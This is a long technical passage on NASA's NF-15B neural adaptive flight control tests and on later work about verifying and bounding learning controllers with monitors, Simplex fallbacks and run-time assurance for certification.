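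### Limiting the networks' commands

The networks ran on a separate processor with no backup. This made the hardware and software simpler, but a single fault could send a false command to the flight computers. The engineers worried most about a hardover, in which a control surface moves rapidly to an extreme position and stays there.

The engineers put the protective limits in the flight computers, which had four redundant channels and software developed to a higher standard than the networks' software. The limits therefore did not depend on the network software working correctly. *F-15 IFCS*, a set of slides by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, calls this a limited authority system.

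The simplest limits switched off the networks if the aircraft left a permitted range of speed, altitude, attitude or acceleration. In simulation, these limits failed to contain a hardover. When Larson and colleagues inserted a full nose-up command, the system disengaged at 6 g, six times the force of gravity, but the aircraft had enough momentum to reach about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the system never disengaged, because the sideways acceleration stayed just inside its limit. The pilots had asked that acceleration change by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight when the system disengaged.

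The engineers therefore added a floating limiter, which keeps a moving window around the network's command. The command can change at full speed within the window, which follows it slowly. If the command reaches the edge, the limiter holds it there, the network stops learning, and a timer starts. If the command is still at the edge when the time runs out, the system returns to the conventional controller. A command beyond a wider, fixed range triggers that return immediately. With the floating limiter, the simulated hardover reached only about 2.3 g.

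A jammed surface requires a large, lasting correction, so a window that always moved slowly would have cut off the networks when they were most needed. The engineers therefore gave the limiter three settings. In pitch, the window could initially move by only 1 degree per second squared each second. For three seconds after a stabilator locked in its normal position, the window could move at 50 times that rate, and after that at 90 times the initial rate. (The stabilators are the two halves of the horizontal tail, which pivot as whole surfaces and provide most of the aircraft's control in pitch and roll.) The network's command could stay at the edge of the window for only a tenth of a second.

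Structural damage was another danger, because a failed surface makes the others move in unusual combinations. The team had a program that predicted 45 loads on the airframe, but it needed too much memory for the flight computer, so they ran it on the ground. For each planned manoeuvre, they simulated a hardover at half-second intervals, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They would not fly a test if the predicted loads exceeded 80% of the design limit, unless a further analysis using recorded pilot inputs brought the figure down.

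Simulations suggest that Larson and colleagues' limiter would have contained a hardover, but it never had to stop a runaway network in flight. Bosworth reports that the only safety disengagements during flights were due to very aggressive flying by the pilots.

### The flights

The engineers cleared the research controller for flight between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, from 275 knots up to Mach 0.95. The handling tests with failures took place at one condition within that envelope, 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75.

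Pilots first flew the research controller with the networks off, then turned the networks on with a healthy aircraft, and then added failures, starting with the mildest. At each step they tapped the controls to check for vibration, made small movements to check the response, and worked up to hard turns and rolls. They also disengaged the system during these manoeuvres to see how much the aircraft jolted. The jolts were mild. Most loads stayed below 70% of the design limit, but a few on the ailerons reached 84%.

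Switching on a network with a selected failure took up to 14 button presses. The control room cleared each press before the pilot or flight test engineer made it, then confirmed the selection from the aircraft's data, to prevent anyone from selecting the wrong failure by accident. Control room displays plotted the network weights and showed any exceeded limit in red until the pilot reset the system. Engineers could watch the learning on these displays, but they could not have caught a hardover within the tenth of a second that the limiter allowed.

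In the handling tests, pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, satisfactory without improvement. Ratings of 4 to 6 are Level 2, where the pilot can do the task but has to work harder, and ratings of 7 to 9 are Level 3, with major deficiencies. The project's goal was for adaptation to improve handling by one level after a simulated failure.

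Pilots also rated the tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft swinging. A rating of 1 means no tendency, 4 means an oscillation that does not grow, and 5 means one that grows when the pilot tries to fly precisely.

The pilot flew two tasks. In the first, he flew in formation beside an F-18, moved out of position and returned. For a good rating, he had to keep his wingtip lined up with a target area around the other aircraft's cockpit for 75% of the time. In the second, he followed an F-18 through a 3 g turn from 1,000 to 1,500 feet away and held his gunsight on it. The most precise part required keeping the gunsight within 5 thousandths of a radian of the target for 75% of the time, which is 5 to 7.5 feet at that distance.

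### Adaptation to a loss of stability

The canards normally move with the angle at which the wing meets the air, which keeps the aircraft stable in pitch. The engineers simulated a loss of stability by multiplying this movement by a number below one. At zero the canards did not move, and at −0.5 they moved half as far as usual in the opposite direction.

With the multiplier at −0.5, one pilot rated the first part of the gunsight task 4 without adaptation and 3 with it, an improvement of one level. In formation, he noticed an oscillation (rated 4) that disappeared once the networks were on. The other pilot's rating for precise formation flying improved from 4 to 2, also one level, but his rating for getting back into position worsened by one level, from 3 to 4. During the gunsight task, he found that adaptation slightly improved handling in pitch but worsened it from side to side.

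These differences are small because the aircraft was more stable after the failure than the aerodynamic model had predicted, so the networks had little to correct. The simulator's error was on the safe side, but it could as easily have made the aircraft seem more stable than it was.

The engineers changed the software to allow larger negative multipliers and flew again. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports stability margins from these flights instead of pilot ratings. An unstable aircraft needs a certain minimum of control to stay in the air, so the useful gain margin here is how far the gain can *fall* before the loop becomes unstable. These are his measurements, with the gain margins converted from decibels to percentages:

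| Canard multiplier | Gain could fall by, networks off | Gain could fall by, networks on | Phase margin off | Phase margin on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not yet flown | 12° | not yet flown |

The programme's best evidence for adaptation is that the margins stayed roughly constant with it as the failure got worse. Without adaptation, they shrank steadily, and the aircraft was close to instability at −1.75.

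However, such margins apply only to fixed gains, and the weights were still changing. Bosworth therefore calculated the margins from the weights' average values during the test, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. At −1.5, the pilot repeated a manoeuvre, moving the stick back and forth faster and faster. The weights kept changing, and one reached its cap. The response came closer to the reference model, but the rising gain also reduced the margin at high frequencies and produced a resonance at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warns that further adaptation could eventually have set off structural vibrations. The learning rule did not measure the margin, so a shrinking margin would not have stopped adaptation while the tracking error was still falling.

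This resembles the simple controller whose gain kept rising long after the machine was stable. The problem appeared in flight only with deliberate, unusual stick movements, but Bosworth notes that a gust or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have the same effect.

### Adaptation to a jammed tail surface

For the other failure, the engineers froze the left stabilator either at its normal position for level flight or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. This halves the aircraft's response in pitch and makes it roll when the pilot wants only to pitch. The unwanted roll is faster than the pitch.

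Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the two pilots' ratings for precise formation flying:

| Left stabilator frozen | Pilot | Networks off | Networks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| At normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° away | A | 3 | 2 |
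| 2° away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation helped Pilot A a little in one case. Pilot B had a roll oscillation in two of his three tests and rated the worse one 5 on the oscillation scale.

The gunsight task was no better overall. With the stabilator at its normal position, Pilot A's rating for getting onto the target improved from 5 to 3, but he noticed oscillations that he had not experienced with the networks off. With the stabilator 2 degrees from its normal position, Pilot B's rating for precise tracking in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6.

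Pilot A's first two ratings in the table show how easily a test like this can mislead. On his first attempt with the jammed surface, he complained of a "real huge PIO tendency" (pilot-induced oscillation). A fault in one of the aircraft's control channels ended the flight before he could try it with the networks on. He repeated the test without adaptation on a later day, by which time he had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, and rated the same failure 3. Both pilots were moving the stick diagonally without realising it, which cancelled much of the unwanted roll. The networks met the goal of improving the handling by one level when compared with Pilot A's first attempt, but did not improve it when compared with his second.

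Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not practised on the milder failures. This would be a better test of an emergency, since an airline pilot would not have practised flying with a jammed tail either.

To find the cause of the oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The main cause was a weight that passed the roll command to the pitch network. It reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, as intended, but it also distorted the roll response. A weight in the roll network could have corrected the distortion. Its value in flight was −0.15, and moving it to its cap of −0.5 in the model restored a normal response.

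The dead zones, a precaution against learning from noise, also prevented the networks from learning to stop the oscillation. Formation flying mostly needs corrections in pitch, so the roll errors stayed small enough for the dead zone to exclude them, even while the aircraft was oscillating. Smaller dead zones would have let the roll network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to small errors.

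### The revised controller

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, describe how the engineers revised the networks and flew them again. They found a deeper fault in the choice of inputs. One input included the output of the PID controller, which is calculated from the same tracking error as the learning signal. The PID output and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so that input's weight tended to grow in only one direction. Commands also took 50 to 60 milliseconds to pass between the network processor and the flight computers. This delay caused errors that no weight could remove, and the weight grew in response. If the weight grew enough, the aircraft would oscillate, which would increase the error and make the weight grow further.

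The engineers removed that input. They also replaced 23 separate dead zones with three, one for each axis. With the old dead zones, one roll weight had received almost no information and another nearly all of it, so the weights could not adjust together. The new roll network ignored errors below 2 degrees per second. The yaw network now learned from the sideslip angle, the sideways angle between the nose and the direction of flight.

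Two further changes affected the learning rule. The first slowed learning during violent manoeuvres, using

Ĝ = G ÷ (1 + BᵀRB)

where R is a matrix of constants chosen by the designer. If BᵀRB is zero, learning runs at full speed, and if it is 3, at a quarter of that. The second change multiplied every weight by a number slightly below one at each step, so that weights which were not helping would shrink. With a factor of 0.999, for example, and 80 steps a second, an unused weight would halve about every nine seconds. This limits the drift seen in the earlier flights, but it also means that the controller gradually forgets a correction unless new errors renew it.

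Pilots flew the revised controller with the left stabilator frozen at its normal position. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original networks and 3 with the revised ones. The revised networks therefore met the goal of improving handling by one level, on average, for this failure and task. When the pilot banked the aircraft from side to side, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 to 7 degrees per second.

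Burken and colleagues say they would need more pilot ratings to be sure. A one-point difference on the Cooper-Harper scale is small when one pilot's rating of the same failure had changed by two points. The halved roll error is somewhat better evidence because it does not rely on opinion. But the engineers had revised the controller after studying this failure, and then tested it on the same one.

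### Simpler controllers on the F/A-18

The dead zones and weights had made the F-15 system hard to analyse, so NASA next asked how much of this complexity was necessary. In flights around 2010 and 2011, its engineers compared three adaptive controllers on an F/A-18, which kept its production control system as a backup. The simplest had one adjustable parameter in pitch and one in roll. The next had the same parameters, with extra terms in its learning rule to slow and damp the learning. The third had a second parameter in each axis.

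Two pilots flew all three adaptive controllers, and one that did not adapt, through a range of simulated failures. Jacob Schaefer, Curtis Hanson and colleagues at NASA reported in 2011 that performance generally improved with complexity. In a failure that made the aircraft pitch when the pilot rolled, handling improved from Level 2 without adaptation to Level 1 with the most complex controller. Adaptation also helped when the left stabilator was frozen. The researchers noted that each addition to the controller would probably require more work to verify.

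Even the most complex of these controllers had only four adjustable parameters in pitch and roll, compared with seven in the F-15's pitch network alone, so there are far fewer combinations to test. The results suggest that a controller small enough for people to check can still provide some of the benefit of adaptation. But the tests covered selected failures and two pilots, and they do not show that four parameters would be enough for unanticipated damage.

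### The X-62A and other recent flights

The best-known flights since then have used much larger networks, but these learned on the ground. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental controllers. In December 2022, it began flying with software agents that had learned air combat in simulation by trial and error. By September 2023, the agents were flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, first defensively, then offensively, and eventually nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet.

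The protection was similar to NASA's, with safety pilots aboard who could switch off the agents. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the programme, said they did not need to do so during the dogfights. The increments differed from NASA's because the developers revised the system between series of flights, instead of having it revise itself in the air. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

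In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter with a safety pilot aboard. By the third flight, it was manoeuvring against a real aircraft at long range. In April 2025, a small drone from Delft University of Technology beat champion human pilots in a race, using a neural network that had also learned in simulation and that commanded the drone's motors directly.

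Some researchers have combined the two approaches. Neural-Fly, which engineers at the California Institute of Technology published in 2022, trains a network beforehand on 12 minutes of drone flight data and then freezes most of it. Only a small set of coefficients adapts to the wind during flight. This leaves a much smaller learning problem to analyse, though a small drone in a wind tunnel is very different from a passenger aircraft.

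### Why these flights are not enough for civil certification

Burken and colleagues' slides listed the question "How can we certify a Neural Network?" and noted that some of the listed questions would go unanswered. NASA's engineers were clearing one research aircraft for a few carefully chosen tests, flown by test pilots at 15,000 feet or higher. A civil regulator has to approve a whole fleet, flown by ordinary crews in all weathers and close to the ground. A few dozen ratings from two pilots and some tens of flights provide almost no evidence that a system would meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

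More tests of the same kind would not fully close this gap. The engineers set the floating limiter separately for each type and size of failure, which was possible because the crew selected the failure from a menu. For the milder group of canard failures, the window in pitch moved 90 times more slowly than for a stabilator frozen at its normal position. In a real emergency, nobody would tell the computer what had broken. A single setting loose enough for every failure would give less protection against a runaway network, while a tight one might disengage the network just as it started to help. The designer could add software to diagnose the damage and choose the setting, but the certifier would need evidence about that software too.

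The conventional controller was also a safer fallback in these tests than it would be in service. The failures were simulated, so disengaging the research system gave the pilot back an aircraft with a working tail. Even so, the engineers did not freeze the stabilator more than 4 degrees from its normal position, because the sudden return to normal would have been too violent. If a wing or tail were actually damaged, it would still be damaged after the network was switched off, and the pilot would have to rely on a controller designed for an intact aircraft.

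## How can a controller be checked and limited while it learns?

The NF-15B's floating limiter relied on the crew to select the failure, but a protective system in service has to work from the aircraft's own measurements. Engineers have built some of these systems to estimate how well the learning is going, and others to keep the machine safe even if the learning goes badly. The second kind has been easier to justify convincingly, because the argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

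### An error bar on the network's output

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Confidence Tool to show how far engineers could trust a neural network's output at each moment. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes how it draws a band around the output that should contain the correct value with 95% probability. A narrow band means high confidence. The tool doesn't need a correct set of weights for comparison, which is useful because there may not be one.

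The calculation is Bayesian. It treats each weight as uncertain, with a most likely value and a spread that depend on the data the network has learned from so far. The spread of the weights then determines the spread of the output. For a network with two weights, U = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂, whose errors are independent and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the standard deviation of the output is given by

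σ_U² = B₁²σ₁² + B₂²σ₂²

With inputs of 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, σ_U is about 0.41. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, as the tool assumes, the 95% band extends about 0.81 on either side of the output.

A fuller calculation includes how the errors in different weights are related. This would help when two sensors always agree, because the data then determine only the sum of their weights. The errors in the two weights cancel while the sensors agree, so the band is narrow, but it would widen immediately if damage made one sensor read zero.

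Gupta and Schumann showed three simulated runs of the F-15 controller. With a healthy aircraft, the band widened slightly after a pilot command and then narrowed. With a control surface stuck, the network's output was larger and the band much wider. In the worst run, close to the stability limit, the output oscillated widely inside a very wide band. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues then simulated a canard failure in NASA's F-15 simulator at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The band widened sharply after the failure, then narrowed over the next few pilot commands as the network adapted. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, showed a similar result for a left stabilator failure of 2 degrees, with high confidence when the PID controller's errors were small.

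The tool responded sensibly to the failures in these tests. But neither of the two papers on it reports how often the correct value fell outside the band, which is the obvious way to check the 95% claim. Even if the claim is right, the band misses the correct value one time in twenty. The tool's agreement with the PID errors is also less impressive because engineers can measure those errors without it. The tool would be most valuable when the errors are small but the network has learned something wrong.

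A narrow band also doesn't show that the network is useful. In separate simulations, Gupta and colleagues varied the canard failure and compared the aircraft's pitching with the network on and off. The network reduced the initial disturbance for some failures and had no effect on it for others. It didn't noticeably change how the aircraft responded to the pilot afterwards for any of the failures.

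### Novelty detection and stability monitoring

In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues at West Virginia University worked with the programme's first-generation learning network, which estimates corrections to the aircraft's aerodynamic figures. They monitored both the data going into the network and the learning itself.

Their novelty detector learns only what normal flight looks like, because nobody can collect examples of every failure. It treats each moment of flight as a point x with seven coordinates, four from sensors and three from the errors in the aerodynamic figures. It then finds the smallest sphere, with centre a and radius R, that contains all the normal points:

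minimise R², subject to |x − a|² ≤ R² for every normal point

Flight data rarely form a spherical cluster, so the method first transforms them to let the boundary follow a more irregular shape. The detector flags any later point outside the boundary as novel. Engineers can loosen the boundary to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more failures.

The stability monitors measure how well the network's internal structure matches the data it is learning from. Liu and colleagues reduced the many possible measurements to four quantities that behave like Lyapunov functions. Each rises when the network receives data it represents badly, and should fall towards zero as the network learns.

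The detector was trained on 40 seconds of simulated normal flight and then tested on two simulated failures. In one, the left stabilator locked at 3 degrees, and in the other, the right aileron lost half its surface. The novelty scores peaked after each failure and were higher for the aileron. All four stability monitors also spiked. They returned nearly to zero within about 50 frames (2.5 seconds at 20 frames a second) for the stabilator, and took longer for the aileron.

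Detecting both failures is encouraging, but two cases are too few to give a useful estimate of how many failures the system would miss. Liu and colleagues also don't report a false-alarm rate, and their 40-second sample of normal flying is very short, so an ordinary steep turn missing from it might register as novel. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, says the detector identified failures accurately in real time. The thesis also describes a "validity index" for each output, which indicated poor fitting where data were sparse or learning was inadequate.

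To avoid false alarms, *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* uses the size and duration of a novelty to distinguish brief disturbances from failures. But measuring duration takes time, and the NF-15B's floating limiter disconnected a network after only a tenth of a second at its limit, which is two frames of the West Virginia data. A detector that waited ten frames would be too slow to contain a hardover, though it might still help spot gradual problems.

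Deciding what to do with novel data is also difficult, because novelty alone doesn't distinguish a failed sensor from a damaged wing. Liu and colleagues proposed that the detector could block abnormal data from reaching the network. This makes sense if a sensor has failed, but if a wing is damaged, the network needs to learn from the abnormal data.

The group also wanted to give pilots one signal instead of several graphs, perhaps like a traffic light. They tried fuzzy rules, which combine imprecise judgements such as "if two monitors are high and the others are moderate, confidence is low". They also tried Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining partial evidence. Suppose two monitors each give 0.8 support to the claim that learning is stable and leave 0.2 uncommitted. The basic rule combines them into support of

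1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

Combining the results of the four stability monitors is justified if they provide independent evidence. But all four measure the same network learning from the same data, so the combined figure could be far too high. The researchers described their F-15 simulator results as heuristic support for the method, and they were still adjusting the fuzzy rules.

### Letting an unverified controller act

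The Simplex architecture does not require verifying that the network has learned correctly. An unverified complex controller runs the plant, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A monitor switches to the backup before the plant reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it.

The idea came from the problem of upgrading industrial systems. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that had a better process ready but never installed it. The last attempt to modify the control program had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars, and the technician who wrote the program had left.

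Ordinary redundancy doesn't make such upgrades safe. Suppose three computers vote on each command and the majority wins. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, so even a good upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the two faulty computers can outvote the correct one. Sha and colleagues therefore compared each controller's effect on the plant with a set of safety limits, instead of requiring controllers to give identical commands.

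Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Engineers have a slow program they have proved correct and a fast one they cannot verify. They run the fast one, allow it to rearrange the items but not alter them, and check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the output is always correctly sorted, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

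A flight command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether the command is right. Simplex checks only whether the plant would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. If so, Simplex allows the command, even if it is a poor one.

Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one. The secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had then been in use for over 25 years. According to Sha, while the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. Neither controller learns, but the same arrangement could include one that does.

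### The recoverable region

The set of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant safe is its recoverable region. For a car approaching an obstacle, it follows from the stopping distance. Suppose the car travels at speed v, its brakes slow it by b, and there is a delay τ before they take effect. If the speed stays constant during the delay, the switch must come when the distance to the obstacle is still at least

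d = vτ + v²/(2b)

At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the vehicle needs 2 + 40 = 42 metres to stop. Beyond that distance, the learning controller may drive without restriction. At 42 metres the fallback has to take over, even if the learning controller was about to brake in time.

If the learning controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² during the delay instead of holding a constant speed, the car would need about 43.2 metres. Engineers therefore have to calculate the region for the worst command the controller could give before the switch takes effect.

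For an aircraft, which has no single stopping distance, engineers can use a Lyapunov function V for the simple controller. They look for a value c such that, whenever V is at most c, the simple controller keeps V falling and stays within all control surface and structural limits. The monitor then has to keep V below c, with some margin for delay. The true recoverable region may be larger than the one engineers can prove. If the proven region is small, the system is safe but the learning controller has little freedom.

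### Replacing or retraining the controller

The 1995 report describes how to replace a controller while the plant is running. The system runs the new controller alongside the old one on live data, but doesn't use its commands until its output has settled. It then switches the new controller on and the old one off. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, audience members could rewrite the control program as it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

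An inverted pendulum is an easy test in one respect, because its equations are well known and did not change during the demonstration. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the approach to a more realistic process, thin-film deposition in semiconductor manufacturing. In *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, Kloos and Majumdar describe the same basic arrangement, in which a supervisor returns control to the old controller if the new one might break a safety condition.

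Learning in service is like upgrading the controller very often. The proof of safety doesn't depend on the controller's weights, so it still holds after they change. Crenshaw (2008), summarising a 2001 article by Sha, describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

A later variant for neural controllers also retrains the network online when the fallback intervenes, and returns control to it when conditions allow. Its developers tried it on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas. The retraining is meant to make interventions rarer, but safety doesn't depend on whether it succeeds.

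Simplex guarantees no better performance than the fallback can achieve. If the learning controller is bad enough, the fallback will run the plant most of the time.

### What still has to be proved

The work of verification moves from the learning controller to the parts around it. The car shows what can go wrong with each:

| Part | What engineers must show | What an error does to the car |
|---|---|---|
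| Monitor | It calculates the region correctly and checks often enough | With a check only every half-second, the car can travel 10 m between checks, so the switch must come by 52 m |
| Switch | It connects the fallback in time, even if the learning controller has crashed | Each extra 0.1 s of delay uses up 2 m |
| Fallback | It recovers the plant from every state in the region | If it brakes less hard than planned, 42 m is too short |
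| Plant model | It is accurate enough to predict the recovery | On a wet road that halves the braking, the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s |
| Sensors | Their errors are within the margin allowed | If the measured distance is 3 m too long, the car hits the obstacle at 5.5 m/s |

The learning controller must also be unable to damage the other parts. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the architecture, the simple controller runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible. Sha and colleagues gave software modules separate areas of memory. They also suggested giving the safety software higher priority on the processor, so that a runaway program could not use up the time the safety software needs.

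*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how aviation rules would apply to this division of labour. Developers assign functions a level from A to E, with A requiring the strictest development process. For a conventional function that needs level A overall, they might develop the monitor and backup to level A and the complex function only to level C. Sha describes an existing case in which a level C flight guidance system gives commands to a level A autopilot.

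Fenn and colleagues find that current practice sets three conditions for a function based on machine learning. The function itself must still be assured to level C, the monitor must correctly detect all the function's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and none of those failures may disable the monitor. They think engineers could meet the third condition by keeping the monitor separate from the function, but they are unsure whether the first two are feasible.

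How hard it is to detect every failure depends on what the monitor measures. If a network recognises runways in camera images, a monitor would have to decide whether there really was a runway, which is the problem the network was meant to solve. Fenn and colleagues note that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning. A flight controller's effect on altitude, speed and attitude is much easier to check, because independent sensors measure these directly.

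### Too much switching

A fallback that is safe for occasional use may not be safe for constant use. Suppose a learning controller always accelerates towards the obstacle. At the boundary of the region, the fallback brakes and the car slows a little, which shortens its stopping distance and brings the state back inside. The learning controller then takes over and accelerates again, so the car could alternate between accelerating and braking many times a second. In an aircraft, this might shake the structure or prevent the pilot from flying accurately. Rapid switching can also destabilise a plant that either controller would keep stable by itself.

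One remedy is to return control only when the system is well inside the region, for example when the car has 20 metres to spare, or after a minimum time. *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions* (Ferreira and Krogh, 1998) gives sufficient conditions for a switching strategy to remain stable and tests the strategy on controlling the depth of a submerged vessel. But the method uses neural networks to estimate the regions, so a certifier would need evidence about those networks too.

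The frequency of switching also affects the numbers. If the fallback is needed once in 1,000 flight hours and fails once in a million uses, the combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

If a poor learning controller triggers the fallback ten times an hour, the failure rate rises to 10⁻⁵. The calculation also assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail in the conditions that trigger it, but severe turbulence could easily both trigger the fallback and make it fail.

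A filter avoids abrupt switches by changing an unsafe command only as much as necessary. For the car, ignoring the delay, let h = d − v²/(2b) be the spare distance. The filter requires that h never shrink faster than αh, where α is a constant, so h can approach zero but not cross it. If u is the commanded acceleration, this gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second and the car at 20 m/s, the controller may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when the obstacle is 80 metres away. At 60 metres it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. The function h is called a control barrier function. In a vehicle with several controls and safety limits, the filter searches for the permitted command closest to the original one.

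In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) studied whether such a filter could help a neural controller, including one that keeps learning, meet US military airworthiness criteria. In the two sections of the criteria they examined, they found two criteria that would be hard to satisfy by verifying the network directly. They argue that the filter can fully support compliance with one but only partly with the other. The criterion it only partly supports concerns software that could contribute to hazards, and the filter prevents only the hazards that its designers have expressed as limits. For example, a filter that only keeps an aircraft inside a geographic boundary would not prevent a stall.

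### When the plant itself has changed

Physical failures, which adaptive flight control was meant to handle, are the hardest case for Simplex. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that the architecture deals well with software failures but may not work after a physical failure, because the plant no longer behaves like the one the designers analysed.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a deviation x grows according to

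x' = ax + u

and the controls can supply a correction u of at most 1 in either direction. If a = 1, a fallback can recover from any deviation smaller than 1. Beyond that, the deviation grows faster than full control can reduce it. If damage changes a to 2, the limit drops to 0.5. An aircraft flying at x = 0.7 was safely inside the region a moment earlier, and now no controller can recover it. The monitor, still using the old limit, would show nothing wrong.

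Engineers could restrict the healthy aircraft to deviations below 0.5 so that it could still recover from this particular damage. This would reduce performance on every flight and would not protect against worse damage. Wang and colleagues instead combine Simplex with a fallback designed to tolerate physical faults, and use an estimate of how far the plant has departed from its model to help decide when to switch. This extends the protection to a class of physical failures, but engineers have to define that class and verify the more complicated fallback.

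If a wing is badly damaged, conventional controllers may be unable to fly the aircraft. The roles are then reversed, and the adaptive controller becomes the last resort. Rushby suggests that a certifier might relax its concerns about the adaptive software in this case, since the aircraft could otherwise be lost. The certifier would be much more worried about whatever turns the adaptive mode on.

### American Airlines flight 903

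On 12 May 1997, an automatic safeguard made it harder for the crew of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, to recover from a major upset. According to Rushby, the aircraft really was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but the fault-detection system treated this rate as implausible and reset a data bus, which deprived the pilots of their instruments. The crew still recovered the aircraft and landed.

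The assumption behind the safeguard was reasonable, since airliners almost never roll that fast and such a reading usually comes from a faulty sensor. The safeguard failed because unusual readings are likely to be true in an emergency. A novelty detector trained on normal flight could make the same mistake.

A switch to adaptive control could do more harm than a temporary loss of instruments. Suppose that damage requiring the adaptive mode occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and that the monitor gives a false alarm once in 100,000 hours. Even if the monitor never missed a real case, there would be 100 false alarms for each genuine one. Most of the time, the adaptive controller would therefore be replacing a conventional controller on a healthy aircraft. Either it would have to be safe on healthy aircraft too, or false alarms would have to be far rarer.

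Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the switch, perhaps until the aircraft is beyond recovery. Rushby proposes deriving the trigger from the safety case, so that the switch happens only when an assumption the conventional system relies on has failed.

### The current standard and recent experience

Simplex and related designs are generally called run-time assurance. The aviation standard for it is F3269, which the standards organisation ASTM International first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened in 2021 to aircraft systems generally. It describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex function, which may be one that developers cannot assure to the usual level, using trusted inputs, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Following the standard is not enough for certification, because the applicant must still show the regulator that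 the monitor and recovery functions are adequate for the particular aircraft.

Fenn and colleagues have doubts about machine learning, but they consider the evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation compelling. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force introduced in 2014, follows the same pattern, with the pilot in place of the unverified controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and at the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, because pilots would have switched off a system that often intervened needlessly. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

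By 2025, verifying a sophisticated controller before operation was still usually intractable, and run-time assurance was an increasingly popular alternative. Civil aviation has an example of automatic takeover in Garmin's Autoland, which can land a light aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. The FAA first certified it in 2020. In December 2025, it engaged automatically when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and completed its first landing in a real emergency. According to the operator, the two pilots were wearing oxygen masks and fully conscious, but chose to leave it on because of the icing, the cloud and the mountains below. Autoland had therefore taken over from pilots who were not incapacitated, but this did no harm, because it could land the aircraft and the pilots could have switched it off.

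## What must be verified again after a change?

A monitor with a verified fallback lets engineers replace a controller without fully verifying the new version, but they still have to work out what else on the aircraft relied on the old one. This work is expensive in conventional avionics. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) report in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* that for all but trivial changes, the cost of recertifying a system depends on the size of the whole system rather than that of the change. For many changes, it approaches or exceeds the original cost.

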